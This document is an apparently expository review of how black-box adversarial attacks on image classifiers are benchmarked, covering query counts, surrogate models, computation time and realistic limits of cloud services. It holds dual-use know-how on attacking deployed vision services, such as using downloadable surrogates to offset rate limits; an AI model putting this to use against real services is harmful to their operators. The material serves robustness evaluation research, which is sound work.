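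An attack's settings can matter as much as its design, even on the same images. When Lord and colleagues compared GFCS with P-RGF on VGG-16, P-RGF needed a median of 128 queries with its own default settings and 48 with those of a rival attack. GFCS needed a median of 6, so the change in settings reduced its advantage from a factor of 21 to a factor of 8.

Using the same settings for every attack can also make a comparison unfair. Huang and Zhang tuned the learning rate for each attack but gave them all the same number of samples per update, which put P-RGF with a transferred start at a disadvantage on ImageNet. They also ran only the tiled version of P-RGF, which may not suit small images of digits. Either choice could explain part of P-RGF's failure on MNIST.

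An attack's relative performance can change greatly with the test conditions, as Subspace Attack shows. In Yan and colleagues' ℓ∞ tests on ImageNet, it needed about half as many queries as the bandit attack. When Yang and colleagues adapted it to the ℓ2 norm and gave it one surrogate instead of three, it needed about twice as many as the bandit attack. The second test doesn't refute the first, because the norm, the settings and the number of surrogates all changed. But the advantage in the first test applies only to similar conditions.

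Developers have a reason to tune their own attack more carefully than competing ones, and they also know it better. Independent testing reduces this bias, but testers can introduce mistakes when they adapt an attack's code to a norm or dataset it wasn't designed for. It helps to check first whether the code reproduces the original result under the original conditions.

### Square Attack as a baseline

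In the tests by Yang and colleagues, P-RGF averaged 637.4 queries on Inception-v3, in line with Cheng and colleagues' own results of 649 with tiles and 745 without. But Square Attack, which uses no surrogate, averaged only 351.9 queries in the same tests.

Cheng and colleagues could not compare P-RGF with Square Attack, which appeared later in 2019 and reduced the number of queries an attacker needs without a surrogate. On Inception-v3, SimBA++ uses 16% fewer queries than Square Attack and LeBA uses 31% fewer, far smaller savings than they achieve over SimBA.

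BlackboxBench ranks P-RGF above Square Attack, but its summary covers a ResNet-50, the target on which P-RGF saved the most queries in Cheng and colleagues' tests. BlackboxBench also limits the ℓ2 perturbation to 3, whereas Yang and colleagues allowed 16.4 on Inception-v3. Given these differences, neither ranking is necessarily wrong. Square Attack also did better than BASES and TREMBA on adversarially trained targets when Djilani and colleagues gave those two attacks ordinary surrogates.

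Square Attack benefits from a good starting pattern. Suya and colleagues found that Square Attack's first query against Inception-v3, a random pattern chosen without any feedback, succeeded on about 35% of images. An attack with a surrogate may therefore have a low median query count in such a test just because many images are easy to attack. Suya and colleagues recommend also testing targeted attacks, smaller perturbation budgets and adversarially trained targets, where the attacks differ more.

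### What the query count leaves out

A query count leaves out the work an attacker does before or between queries, such as training a simulator or a generator, and the data this work requires. TREMBA, for example, trains its generators on ImageNet validation images. These images were not in the target's training set, but they come from the same collection and have the same labels, so the attacker has unusually suitable data.

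Surrogates trained on the target's own data give an attack a larger advantage. In Yan and colleagues' tests without dropout, Subspace Attack needed almost 90% fewer queries with such surrogates than with ones trained on a small separate set. A results table would list both versions as Subspace Attack. Researchers may also have tried several surrogates and reported only the best. *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* finds that a transfer attack with a randomly chosen surrogate can do far worse than a black-box attack that queries the target.

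Local computation also affects the ranking of transfer attacks. Researchers usually give each attack the same number of optimisation steps, but a step can take much longer in one attack than in another. In targeted tests by Suya and colleagues, MIDI-FGSM did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM after 100 steps, but it ran nearly twice as fast and did better when both had the same amount of time. MIDI-FGSM's success rate rose from below 20% to nearly 80% when it ran for long enough, so results at the customary 40 steps had greatly understated how well it could perform.

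Attacks that make fewer queries can require more computation. Suya and colleagues compared a Bayesian optimisation attack with RayS, a random search, on Inception-v3, giving both attacks only the top label. Bayesian optimisation succeeded more often at low query counts, but RayS succeeded much more often in the same computing time. The Bayesian attack's Gaussian process slows down as it accumulates queries because its matrix has a row and a column for each one. When the attacks had access to scores, Square Attack beat the Bayesian attack on both measures. P-BO adds a surrogate to Bayesian optimisation, so it would need its own timing test.

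Whether an attacker should save queries or computation depends on the price of each. *Do Not Overestimate Black-box Attacks* (Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström, 2022) estimates that a cloud image classifier charges about $1 per thousand queries and takes 0.5 to 2 seconds to respond to each one. At those rates, a thousand queries sent in sequence take 8 to 33 minutes, and an attack that saves 100 queries per image saves 10 cents and up to about three minutes.

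### Can a real attacker get scores and good surrogates?

Most score-based attacks assume that the target returns a score for every class, but many services return scores only for the top classes. Clarifai's models, for example, return scores for at most 200 classes, and Google Cloud Vision has tens of thousands of possible labels. Suya and colleagues found only one earlier attack designed for targets that return only the top scores.

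The missing scores matter little in an untargeted attack. The correct class remains the top class until the attack succeeds, so the attacker can always see its score. In a targeted attack, the chosen class may start far below the visible ones, leaving the attacker with no score to raise. The attacker can instead start from an image of the chosen class, as hard-label attacks do, and keep that class visible throughout.

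Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack in this way and let it see only the top class and its score. It did better than the corresponding version of NES, but succeeded on only a little over 30% of images within 100,000 queries. SignFlip, which uses only the label, usually did better. With every score available, attacks succeeded on nearly every image within 10,000 queries. Results for targeted attacks with full scores therefore don't reliably show what an attacker could do against a service that returns only a few scores.

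Laboratory tests also tend to give the attacker direct access to the network's input. A real service may receive a compressed image, then decode and resize it before classifying it. Wu and colleagues point out that JPEG compression can remove part of a perturbation, and that many attacks assume the attacker knows the network's input size. Some test code sends pixel values outside the valid range, which a real service would reject.

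Wu and colleagues tested SimBA, Square Attack and the bandit attack on 1,000 ImageNet images, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and a limit of 1,000 queries. Square Attack and the bandit attack succeeded much less often when they had to change the image before encoding and resizing. The bandit attack succeeded less often because resizing skips some pixels of a large image, so changing those pixels has no effect on the scores. SimBA succeeded on only about 5% of images either way. Wu and colleagues describe these as attacks on cloud services, but the service appears to have been DeepAPI, which they built themselves from standard classifiers. None of the three attacks used a surrogate, so the results don't show how much preprocessing would hurt attacks that do.

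The assumption about surrogates is easier to defend for everyday objects than for specialised images. Anyone can download good ImageNet classifiers, and attacks that use them as surrogates, including BASES and CG-Attack, have succeeded on real services. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have No Label Space Overlap?* finds that surrogates can make query-based attacks much more efficient even when they share no labels with the target. It also notes that a simple rate limit can obstruct attacks that need thousands of queries, which gives an attacker a reason to use surrogates.

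An attacker targeting a private medical or industrial classifier may have plenty of ordinary photographs but no images like those the target was trained on. This is probably common, yet Suya and colleagues found no attack designed for an attacker with ample data that overlap only partly, or not at all, with the target's. Assuming access to full scores is realistic for some targets, such as a filter with only a few classes or a model that runs inside encrypted hardware on the attacker's own device. Queries to a model on the attacker's device may be free and unlimited, so computing time matters more than the query count.

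An untargeted attack on a general image-labelling service is realistic because it needs only the top scores and surrogates that are free to download. Published results for targeted attacks are much weaker evidence of what an outsider could do, because those attacks usually rely on every score and on surrogates with the same labels as the target model.
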